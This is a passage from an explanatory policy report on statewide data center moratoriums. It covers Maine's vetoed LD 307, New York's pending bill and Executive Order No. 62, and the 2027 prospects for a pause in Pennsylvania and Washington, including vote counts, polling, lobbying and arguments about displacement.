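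Shapiro's order lasts only until he or a later governor amends or rescinds it. Agreements that developers had already signed and the conditions in their permits would probably remain in force, but a new administration could agree to loosen them or choose not to enforce them. Residents could do little about that under the order, because it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A Washington law would be more durable, although a later governor could still enforce it weakly.

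## What happened to statewide moratoriums elsewhere?

Only New York has a statewide data center moratorium in force, which its governor imposed by executive order. The Maine and New York legislatures each passed a moratorium bill in the first half of 2026. Maine's governor vetoed the bill there, and New York's governor had not acted on the other by early September. There is little evidence on whether a statewide moratorium reduces construction or just moves it to other states, because New York's is less than five months old.

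### Maine: a veto over one paper mill

Maine's bill, LD 307, would have stopped the state and its municipalities from permitting data centers of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027. It would also have created a 13-member council to study where data centers should go. The council's report would have been due on February 1, 2027, giving lawmakers a session to act on it before the pause ended.

The bill passed the House 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it on April 24, 2026.

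Maine Governor Janet Mills supported a moratorium but vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a $550 million data center planned for the former Androscoggin Mill in Jay, a town in her home county. In her veto message, published by the Office of the Governor of Maine (2026), she wrote that "a moratorium is appropriate" because of what massive data centers had done to electricity rates and the environment in other states. Lawmakers had voted down an amendment, which she supported, to exempt the Jay project. She said she would have signed the bill with that exemption.

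The Jay mill closed in 2023, when it made up about 22% of the town's tax base. Governor Mills expected the data center to bring more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. That is $5.5 million of investment per permanent job, about half the average for the Pennsylvania projects that the PA Chamber lists. The developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. Jay is a specific example of the kind of old mill site that Houston Harbaugh, the law firm opposed to Pennsylvania's moratorium, described only in general terms.

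The House failed to override the veto on April 29, voting 72 to 65 in favor, 20 votes short of the 92 needed, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). The override would have failed even if the thirteen members who didn't vote had all supported it. The bill hadn't won two-thirds of either chamber when it first passed, so the governor's position was decisive.

Mills also issued an executive order creating a council to study data centers, and on the day of the veto she signed a law that excludes them from the state's business development tax incentives, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

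### The Jay project stalled anyway

Mills had described the Jay data center project as "under contract" and said it had several permits, but Sentinel Data Centers, the company that was supposed to run it, pulled out within seven weeks of the veto. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported that, according to the town manager, the project was on hold while the mill's owner, JGT2 Redevelopment, talked to other companies.

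The developer helped build the local support she cited. *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills ‘cover’* (O'Connor, 2026) describes emails in which the developer solicited letters of support to help her justify the veto. The support could still be sincere, since Jay had worked on the project for two years and town and school officials wanted the veto to stand. But a governor considering an exemption should probably ask who organized the letters supporting it.

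*Developer revives data center plan for old Maine paper mill* (Valigra, 2026) reported on November 9 that JGT2 has since applied for new permits. A day later, Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said Jay shouldn't be a "testing ground" for data centers (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). Pingree seems less likely than Mills to block a moratorium for the sake of this project, though her remark doesn't commit her to signing one.

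She may soon have to decide, because Senator Nicole Grohoski has resubmitted the moratorium from LD 307 with the same end date, November 1, 2027 (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). The bill could take effect immediately if two-thirds of both chambers vote for it. With a simple majority, it would normally take effect 90 days after the session ends. If lawmakers adjourn in mid-June, the moratorium would start in mid-September and last about six weeks. For a longer moratorium, Grohoski needs either a later end date or many more votes than LD 307 received.

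Maine may also adopt permanent rules before a moratorium. The council Mills created must send its final report to Pingree and the Legislature by January 29. Its draft calls for thorough protections (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*) and would remove several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). Senator-elect Sophie Warren plans a bill based on the council's work. Several towns, including Wiscasset and Wells, adopted their own restrictions in November.

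### New York: the legislature passed one pause and the governor chose another

New York's Legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026. For one year, the act would stop the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing permits for new data centers of 20 MW or more. It would not affect permit renewals or projects already under construction, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*.

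The rest of the act is permanent regulation. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026), a statement from the sponsor, lists environmental impact assessments, separate electricity and water rates for data centers, and labor protections. The act also requires a local public hearing before construction. Because lawmakers passed many of the rules along with the pause, a later legislature would not have to write them all from scratch.

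New York's bill passed the Assembly 102 to 39 and the Senate 44 to 16, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). TechInformed's *New York May Temporarily Freeze New Large Data Centers* gives the Senate count as 43 to 17. Overriding a veto in New York takes 100 votes in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate, so the bill could survive one if its supporters voted the same way again. Maine's bill never had enough support to override a veto.

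When the bill passed, Inside Climate News reported that Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat running for reelection, had said municipalities should decide. Her office called the legislation complex and said it needed more work. On July 14 she instead signed Executive Order No. 62, which took effect immediately, according to *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC11.

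| | Maine's LD 307 | New York's bill | New York's order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest data center covered | 20 MW | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| Permits stopped | State and municipal | State environmental | Discretionary state environmental |
| Length | Until November 1, 2027 | One year | Until the state finishes a study, expected to take about a year |
| Outcome | Vetoed in April 2026 | Awaiting the governor's decision on September 2, 2026 | In force since July 14, 2026 |

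The order allows several projects that the bill would stop. A 30 MW data center falls below the order's threshold. The order also exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, and any project whose state application was already complete, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*. It doesn't cover local permits, so a town can still approve the zoning for a 300 MW campus, but the developer would then have to wait for the state permits the campus needs, such as those for its backup generators.

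New York's executive order has no fixed end date, although many accounts call it a one-year pause. It lasts until the Department of Public Service completes an environmental study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). This ties the length of the pause to the study it is meant to allow time for, but it also gives opponents of data centers a reason to want a slow study. The governor can also rescind the order at any time.

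Supporters of the bill welcomed the order but did not see it as a substitute. Earthjustice (2026) said it would keep urging Hochul to sign the bill. Assemblymember Anna Kelles called the order a step in the right direction in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*. The law firm Cuddy & Feder preferred the order because it focuses on the largest AI data centers. The firm argues in *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium* that signing the bill would have discouraged investment in all kinds of digital infrastructure.

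The bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision on September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*). New York governors often decide on bills as late as December.

### Oregon, other states and Congress

Oregon has no moratorium, though campaigners rallied for one in Salem, the state capital, in September 2026. The Legislature's regular session had ended in March, so lawmakers could not vote on one before 2027 without a special session. It isn't clear what size of data center the moratorium would cover or how long it would last.

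Oregon has tried regulation first, with a 2025 law that puts large data centers in their own class for electricity rates so that regulators can make them pay the costs they cause. The law covers the state's investor-owned utilities but not the Umatilla Electric Cooperative, which supplies Amazon in eastern Oregon. Governor Tina Kotek has since pushed for more limits, but OPB reported that this was unlikely to slow the industry's expansion there.

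By July, legislators in at least a dozen states had proposed moratoriums, but most of the proposals had not gotten far, ABC11 reported. A pause may have been easier to pass in Maine and New York because fewer companies, construction workers and town budgets depended on data centers there than in states like Virginia. Maine had only nine data centers at the time of the veto, according to Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, and New York had not attracted the largest ones. Pennsylvania's dependence on the industry is somewhere in between, with few large data centers running but hundreds of buildings planned.

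Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont called for a national moratorium in December 2025. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed a bill to halt new AI data centers until Congress passes protections for the public. The bill has not passed and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. President Trump has warned states against regulating AI, so he would presumably veto a national halt.

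### Does a pause stop a data center or move it?

A developer who runs into a moratorium can cancel the project, wait or build somewhere else. Opponents of moratoriums usually predict that developers will build somewhere else. The day after Hochul signed her order, business groups warned that it could hurt New York (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). One way it could do so is by sending projects to other states.

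New York will eventually provide a good test of whether a moratorium drives data centers to other states, but it hasn't yet. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put a value on the stopped projects, but a project stopped for a year may still be built. Requests to connect data centers to New York's grid had reached nearly 12,000 MW by May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). At roughly $10 million per MW, $10 billion would build only about 1,000 MW. Many of the other requests may be speculative or duplicate requests in other states, so if one of those data centers opens in Ohio, New York's moratorium may not be the reason.

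The reason the Jay project stalled is also unclear. Bruns's *Maine*, an article in a trade magazine for companies choosing sites, blamed resistance to data centers. That could be right, because Sentinel may have feared another moratorium bill. But the company left after the veto had removed the immediate obstacle, and its statement gave no reason that would settle the question.

There are better-documented cases, but most involve local decisions:

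- **Wisconsin.** Microsoft dropped a site in the village of Caledonia in October 2025 after local opposition, and said it would look for another in the same part of the state.
- **Arizona.** Tucson's council refused in August 2025 to annex the site of a data center called Project Blue. The developer kept the site, which is outside the city, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water.
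- **Seattle.** Two of the four companies whose proposals led to the city's moratorium withdrew before the council voted.
- **Central Washington.** A bitcoin company moved a planned expansion out of the state during the local moratoriums of 2018.

The developers in these cases did change their plans, but in different ways. Microsoft looked for another site nearby, which a statewide moratorium would have prevented. Project Blue's developer changed the design, which is roughly what regulators want. Only the bitcoin company clearly left a state, and bitcoin mining is unusually easy to move because it needs little more than cheap power and an internet connection.

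Singapore may be the closest precedent for a statewide pause. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and started again in 2022. During and after the pause, data centers spread rapidly in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, where much more of the electricity comes from coal. Some would have gone there anyway, since Johor has cheaper land and power and its growth continued after the pause ended. But Singapore is good evidence that a pause can push many data centers elsewhere when a similar site is a short drive away.

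Washington has a border like that with eastern Oregon, where Amazon already has campuses within about an hour's drive of its site in Walla Walla County. Washington requires data centers to meet the state's clean electricity deadlines, but Oregon's 2021 clean electricity law doesn't cover the Umatilla cooperative. A campus that moved across the border could therefore end up with dirtier power and weaker rules.

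A pause can still reduce carbon dioxide emissions even if some of the projects move to another state. Suppose it stops ten data centers that would each have run at 100 MW on gas power. At 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would have emitted about 3.5 million tons a year in total. If power in the next state emits 0.6 tons per megawatt-hour, six relocated data centers would emit about 3.2 million tons a year and seven would emit about 3.7 million, so the pause would raise emissions only if at least seven moved. Nobody has measured what share of projects move after a pause in an American state.

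The length of the pause probably matters too. A company that already owns land in New York and has a place in line for power may well wait a year. It is less likely to wait three years, the length campaigners want in both Washington and Pennsylvania, especially while competitors keep building. A longer moratorium gives the state more time to write rules but makes projects more likely to leave.

### Competition with China

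Technology companies argue that restricting data centers would help China in the race to lead in AI. ABC11 reported that Trump has repeated this argument. The argument depends on a moratorium reducing the total computing power available to American companies by enough to matter.

The first assumption conflicts with the warning about displacement, since a project that moves to Ohio still adds to the country's computing power. Opponents can argue without contradiction that some projects will move and others will be canceled, but the country loses less computing power if more projects move.

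The size of the pause matters just as much. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has about five times as much AI computing performance as China. If it lost a tenth of that, it would still have more than four times as much, and one state's pause on new projects would remove far less than a tenth. But if a long national halt stopped the United States from adding any computing power while China doubled its own every year, China would catch up in about two and a half years. The United States would still add some if companies could finish the data centers they had already started.

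Campaigners such as Food & Water Watch answer the displacement argument by proposing that many states pause together, which would leave developers with fewer places to go. This is a sound reply to concerns about displacement within the United States, and a joint pause would also prevent states from competing to offer the weakest rules. But it strengthens the argument about China, because projects that can't move to another state are more likely to be canceled or built abroad.

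Coordination would also be difficult, because a state that refused to join could attract the investment the others turned away, and it would gain more as more states paused. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* (2026) counts more than 300 data center bills filed nationwide, but most states are debating conditions for the industry, and only New York has stopped issuing permits.

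## Could either legislature pass a moratorium in 2027?

Neither legislature is likely to pass a three-year statewide moratorium in 2027. Pennsylvania will probably let municipalities pause data center applications for a few months, because almost nobody in the state House opposed this in 2026 and Democrats now control the Senate too. Washington's leaders want to regulate data centers, but an attempt to do so failed in 2026 after Amazon and Microsoft lobbied heavily.

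### How Pennsylvania's 2026 bills ended

Pennsylvania legislators introduced many data center bills, but only one measure reached the governor. *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) reports that it was a provision in the July budget deal. The provision requires data centers that use more than 10 MW to disclose their energy and water use.

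| Measure | How far it got |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure of energy and water use | Became law |
| House Bill 2496, local pauses of 180 days | Passed the House 201 to 1; cleared a Senate committee |
| Senate Bill 1345, local pauses of up to 18 months | Cleared two Senate committees, 10 to 1 and 13 to 4 |
| Senate Bill 1359, three-year statewide moratorium | A committee rejected its text as an amendment, 2 to 9 |
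| House Bill 2359, limits on nondisclosure agreements | Passed the House 171 to 31 |
| House Bill 2674, no public utility status for data centers | Passed the House in the last week of the session |

The 180-day pause had the widest support. *Pa. legislature wrestles with how to handle data center developments* (Downard, 2026) reports that the Senate Local Government Committee amended it to cover only new applications and then approved it unanimously. Because of that amendment, the House would have had to vote on the bill again if the full Senate had passed it.

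The same committee approved the 18-month version. The Senate's rules committee then approved it on July 11, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pennsylvania Senate Advances Bill Allowing 18-Month Data Center Moratoriums* (2026). The full Senate never passed either bill.

The statewide moratorium did much worse. At the end of June, a Republican senator tried to replace the 18-month bill with the text of Senator Muth's three-year moratorium, and lost 2 to 9, according to Senator Rosemary Brown's *Senate Committee Votes on Brown’s Statewide Data Center Moratorium Amendment*. (Downard describes the amendment as extending the pause to three years. Brown's account is more specific, and she wrote the amendment.)

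Brown presumably voted for her own proposal, so at most one other member joined her, and most of the committee's Democrats must have voted no. That is a bad sign for a moratorium in a Democratic Senate, though they may have voted no for tactical reasons, because the amendment would have wiped out a bill they liked and came from a Republican in a close race.

Senator Patty Kim, a Democrat, also raised a legal concern about local pauses. Hill County, Texas, had just reversed a one-year moratorium after a developer filed a $100 million lawsuit. Texas counties have little power over land use, so the case is a weak precedent for a pause that a state legislature has authorized. But the threat of such a lawsuit could still frighten officials in a small township.

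Disagreement over policy only partly explains why so little passed. Both chambers voted in 2026 to repeal the sales tax exemption for data centers, yet no repeal reached Shapiro. Republican leaders decided which bills came to the Senate floor, so even a bill backed by a 201 to 1 vote depended on them. Representative Carl Walker Metzgar, a Republican, told Caruso and colleagues that data centers were a "great example" of the legislature's failure to compromise.

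### What has to start again in January

Every bill in the table except the disclosure rule lapsed on November 30. To revive one, a sponsor must file it again under a new number. The bill then needs committee approval and consideration on three separate days in each chamber, and both chambers must pass the same text. The 201 to 1 vote has no legal effect, but the new leaders can infer from it that the bill is easy to pass.

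Sponsors can copy the old bills word for word, so the delay needn't be long. A bill that stalls in 2027 can still pass until the two-year session ends in November 2028.

### What Pennsylvania's voters decided in November

Democrats won control of the Pennsylvania Senate, going from 23 of its 50 seats to 26, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Data center disgust played big role in state Senate flip* (2026). They also enlarged their House majority. A day after the election, they had 111 seats and Republicans had 88, with four races uncalled. Governor Shapiro easily beat Republican Stacy Garrity.

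The Senate race most focused on data centers was in the 40th District, in the northeast. Brown said in a statement that developers have proposed 51 buildings in one borough there, Archbald. Brian Wrightson, a Democrat who has worked in information technology for 40 years, defeated Brown. He told the Altoona Mirror that he would prefer never to see a data center in Pennsylvania.

Mark Pinsley and Eileen Hartnett Albillar also unseated Republican senators, and both named data centers as a major issue in their races, the Altoona Mirror reported. *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office. What Comes Next?* (Rizzo, 2026) lists the newcomers' various goals: moratoriums, environmental studies, an end to tax breaks and more power for local governments to reject proposals. Hartnett Albillar wants to give communities time to revisit their ordinances and decide "if, when and how"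 to accept data centers.

Wrightson would vote for either a 180-day local pause or a three-year statewide one, and would like a moratorium to stop projects already under way. He also wants to change the state planning code, which requires municipalities with zoning to allow data centers somewhere. That change could matter more than any pause to a township that wants to keep data centers out, because a pause would expire and the change wouldn't.

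The results are weak evidence that voters want a statewide moratorium, because both candidates in the 40th District, Brown and Wrightson, supported one. Wrightson differed mainly by going further. In *Data centers are ‘redefining’ midterm races across Pennsylvania* (White, 2026), he said he wanted the state to ban all data center development and that a moratorium would be only a beginning.

The result of the Pennsylvania governor's race, if anything, suggests that a moratorium is less likely to pass. Garrity called for a temporary halt to all data center development, though for less than three years. Shapiro instead proposed conditions for developers, and he won easily.

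Voters also had many other concerns. Republicans were likely to have a hard year even without data centers, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections. Chris Borick, a political scientist and pollster, told White in August that data centers might not decide how or whether people vote in places with no project nearby, but that the issue was likely to matter in very close races. That seems about right for the 40th District, though it is hard to say how many other seats the issue decided.

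### Are there 26 votes in the Pennsylvania Senate?

A bill needs 26 votes to pass the Pennsylvania Senate, which has 26 Democrats. If any Democrat didn't vote for Muth's moratorium, it would need a Republican vote to pass. A bill needs 102 votes in the House, where Democrats could lose nine of their 111 members and still pass it.

Some Republicans may help pass a moratorium. Food & Water Watch described Muth's bill as bipartisan when she introduced it. Garrity's position may also be more useful now than during the campaign, since it gives Republican legislators a precedent for supporting a shorter pause. But Brown, who fought for the three-year version in committee, has lost her seat.

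Support from Pennsylvania's legislative leaders is doubtful. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that in January 2026, party leaders largely supported building more data centers, and House Democrats wouldn't commit to any particular bill. Leaders have moved a long way since then, but toward regulation and local pauses rather than a statewide moratorium. Senator Jay Costa, who is expected to lead the new Senate, said the chamber would be Shapiro's "partner."

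Shapiro may be the biggest obstacle. Before the election, Seal (2026) reported in *With a Trifecta, Pennsylvania Democrats Would Pass Energy Reforms* that the governor might be "the limiting factor" even if his party won the Senate. The day after he won, Shapiro said Democrats would act quickly on the minimum wage, public transit, housing, reproductive freedom and the rights of child sex abuse victims. Data centers weren't on the list. If he vetoed a moratorium, an override would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 34 senators and 136 representatives, far more than Democrats have.

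The local pause has none of these problems. A 180-day version now seems very likely to pass, unless Democrats decide to bargain for something stronger. A one-year statewide pause is less likely but possible, especially if it exempts projects with strong local support. Muth has said she chose three years knowing that others might negotiate a shorter pause.

Passing the local pause first could help or hurt the statewide campaign. Wrightson thinks a six-month pause would at least start the conversation. But legislators who have voted for a local pause can tell angry constituents that they have already acted.

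### What the polls measure

Opposition to data centers is broad and seems to be growing. In February, Quinnipiac University found that 68% of Pennsylvania voters, including 53% of Republicans, would oppose an AI data center in their community, according to Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Are Talking the Talk on Data Center Regulations*. By July, nearly three-quarters were opposed, White reports. Part of that rise could be sampling error.

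Two other pollsters asked about data centers more generally. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found 61% opposed to new data centers, up 12 points in four months. Muhlenberg College found that 64% of Pennsylvania adults see a crisis or a problem.

None of these figures measures support for a statewide moratorium. Quinnipiac asked voters about their own communities. Suppose 74 of every 100 voters oppose a data center nearby, and a third of those would accept one in another county if it paid for its own power. That leaves about 49 who might want a statewide halt, just short of a majority. Support could also be higher, because some people who wouldn't mind a data center nearby may still want the state to write rules first.

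Annenberg's question is closer to the issue, but someone can oppose new data centers and still prefer strict conditions to a moratorium. Muhlenberg's 64% includes both people who see a crisis and people who see a problem, and the latter group may be satisfied with better regulation. A useful poll would describe a three-year pause, mention the jobs and tax revenue it might cost, and offer regulation as an alternative.

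The polls also don't measure how much voters care about the issue. In July, 24% of Pennsylvania voters approved of Shapiro's handling of data centers, 34% disapproved, and about 42% did neither. He went on to win by a wide margin.

### Who supports what in Washington

The legislators most visibly linked to Washington's moratorium campaign, Representatives-elect Jaelynn Scott and Kelabe Tewolde, haven't taken office yet. Focal News reports that both attended the December rally, but that doesn't commit them to sponsoring a bill, and they will hold only two of the House's 98 seats.

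The legislators with more influence prefer regulation. Representative Beth Doglio and Senator Victoria Hunt are writing the 2027 bill, and like Governor Ferguson, they stopped short of calling for a moratorium, Sundberg reports. Doglio chairs the House Environment and Energy Committee, which would probably be the first to consider a moratorium bill, so campaigners need her to at least allow a vote.

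Senate Majority Leader Jamie Pedersen, also a Democrat, told Axios that in hindsight the state's tax breaks had "created a monster" and could raise electricity costs for regular customers. His criticism supports ending the tax breaks, which Ferguson already proposes, more than it supports stopping construction.

Some Democrats openly oppose a pause. In July, Representative April Berg, a progressive known for helping to pass an income tax on millionaires, urged legislators from around the country not to adopt moratoriums. She told them that data centers are part of everything people do and "are not going away", according to *Meet the progressive Democrat bucking data center moratoriums* (Skibell, 2026). She wants smart regulation instead. But in February, Berg and Representative Larry Springer were the only Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee to vote against Doglio's regulatory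 bill, according to *How Washington state lawmakers are trying to regulate data centers* (OPB, 2026).

### What Amazon and Microsoft did to the last bill

The defeat of House Bill 2515, Doglio's regulatory bill, is the best available guide to how a moratorium would fare. The bill passed the House with 51 votes, only one more than it needed. Government Technology's *State Lawmaker* reports that the Senate didn't have the votes, so its budget committee let the bill die. Democrats controlled both chambers at the time.

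Lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon and the industry's trade group fought individual requirements and also tried to remove the bill's entire text. Microsoft's Lauren McDonald testified to the committee that the bill was "uniquely anti-competitive" (Columbia Basin Herald, 2026). Companies also argued that the reporting rules could reveal trade secrets, according to the Washington State Standard. Senator Sharon Shewmake, who supported the bill, said its backers "just got outgunned."

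The companies would presumably fight a moratorium harder than they fought House Bill 2515, which would have let them keep building. Amazon also now has two planned campuses in the state to protect. Both companies are based in the Seattle area, which gives them more influence in Olympia than they would have in most state capitals.

Conditions in Washington favor regulation more in 2027 than they did in 2026. The session is longer, and Governor Ferguson has committed to regulation, telling Santos, "It's getting done this year." He also says data center operators are taking part in the discussions. However, Shewmake did not run for reelection, and she warned that sweeping bills can take years, as the state's main climate law did.

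A moratorium bill could still influence the session even if it doesn't pass. Companies may accept stricter regulation if they think the alternative is a three-year halt. That threat is only credible if more than a couple of legislators support the bill, and the coalition has until late April to find more supporters.

### Where the construction unions stand

Construction unions could decide a close vote, because many Democrats depend on their support. In Pennsylvania, they back Shapiro's conditions for developers, which let construction continue. White describes trade unions as generally supportive of data center development, yet some contributed to Wrightson, who wants to ban it. They may have liked his positions on other issues or expected him to win.

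In Washington, the unions on Governor Ferguson's Data Center Workgroup pointed out that thousands of construction workers were unemployed, so the unions are more likely to oppose a three-year halt than to support one. They could still support regulation, particularly if it required developers to hire union labor.

A moratorium's sponsors could try to reduce union opposition by letting crews finish buildings that already have permits. The campaign would give up little by doing this in Pennsylvania, where developers have started very few of the planned buildings.

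### Did the October protests change anything?

There is no clear evidence that the October protests changed a vote or a policy in either state. In Pennsylvania, the Senate adjourned without acting on any of the pending moratorium proposals. Within weeks of the rally, the House passed House Bill 2674, which would prevent data centers from claiming the public utility status that could let them override local zoning. But the House had already been passing data center bills for months, so the timing is only weak evidence that the rally influenced the vote. The protesters in the Rotunda were also asking for a much broader measure, a statewide moratorium.

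The rally probably didn't make data centers an election issue either, since by August White had already found mentions of them in campaign materials for at least 20 potentially competitive legislative races. The rally may have persuaded some discouraged opponents to vote, as its organizers hoped, but nobody has measured that.

Ferguson's November plan has an even clearer origin. It resembles House Bill 2515, and in May a working group was already expected to draft new legislation. Ferguson cited public sentiment and events around the country to explain his confidence to Santos. Dozens of communities had approved new limits on data centers in the November elections.

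Earlier opposition influenced Shapiro, who said in August that feedback from people in their communities had "really shaped my perspective". He signed his executive order after months of that feedback. One reason he gave was a visit to a Little League field in Archbald, where a corner of a proposed data center would have reached the left field line. This suggests that residents fighting particular projects influenced him more than any single rally at the Capitol.

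The October protests may have done more for the campaign itself. Washington's day of action included events in Walla Walla and Spokane, and groups from both places went to Olympia in December with a more specific demand, a three-year halt. But Front and Centered, a leader of that later push, had already suggested a moratorium on hyperscale data centers in July, so the coalition might well have formed without the October events.
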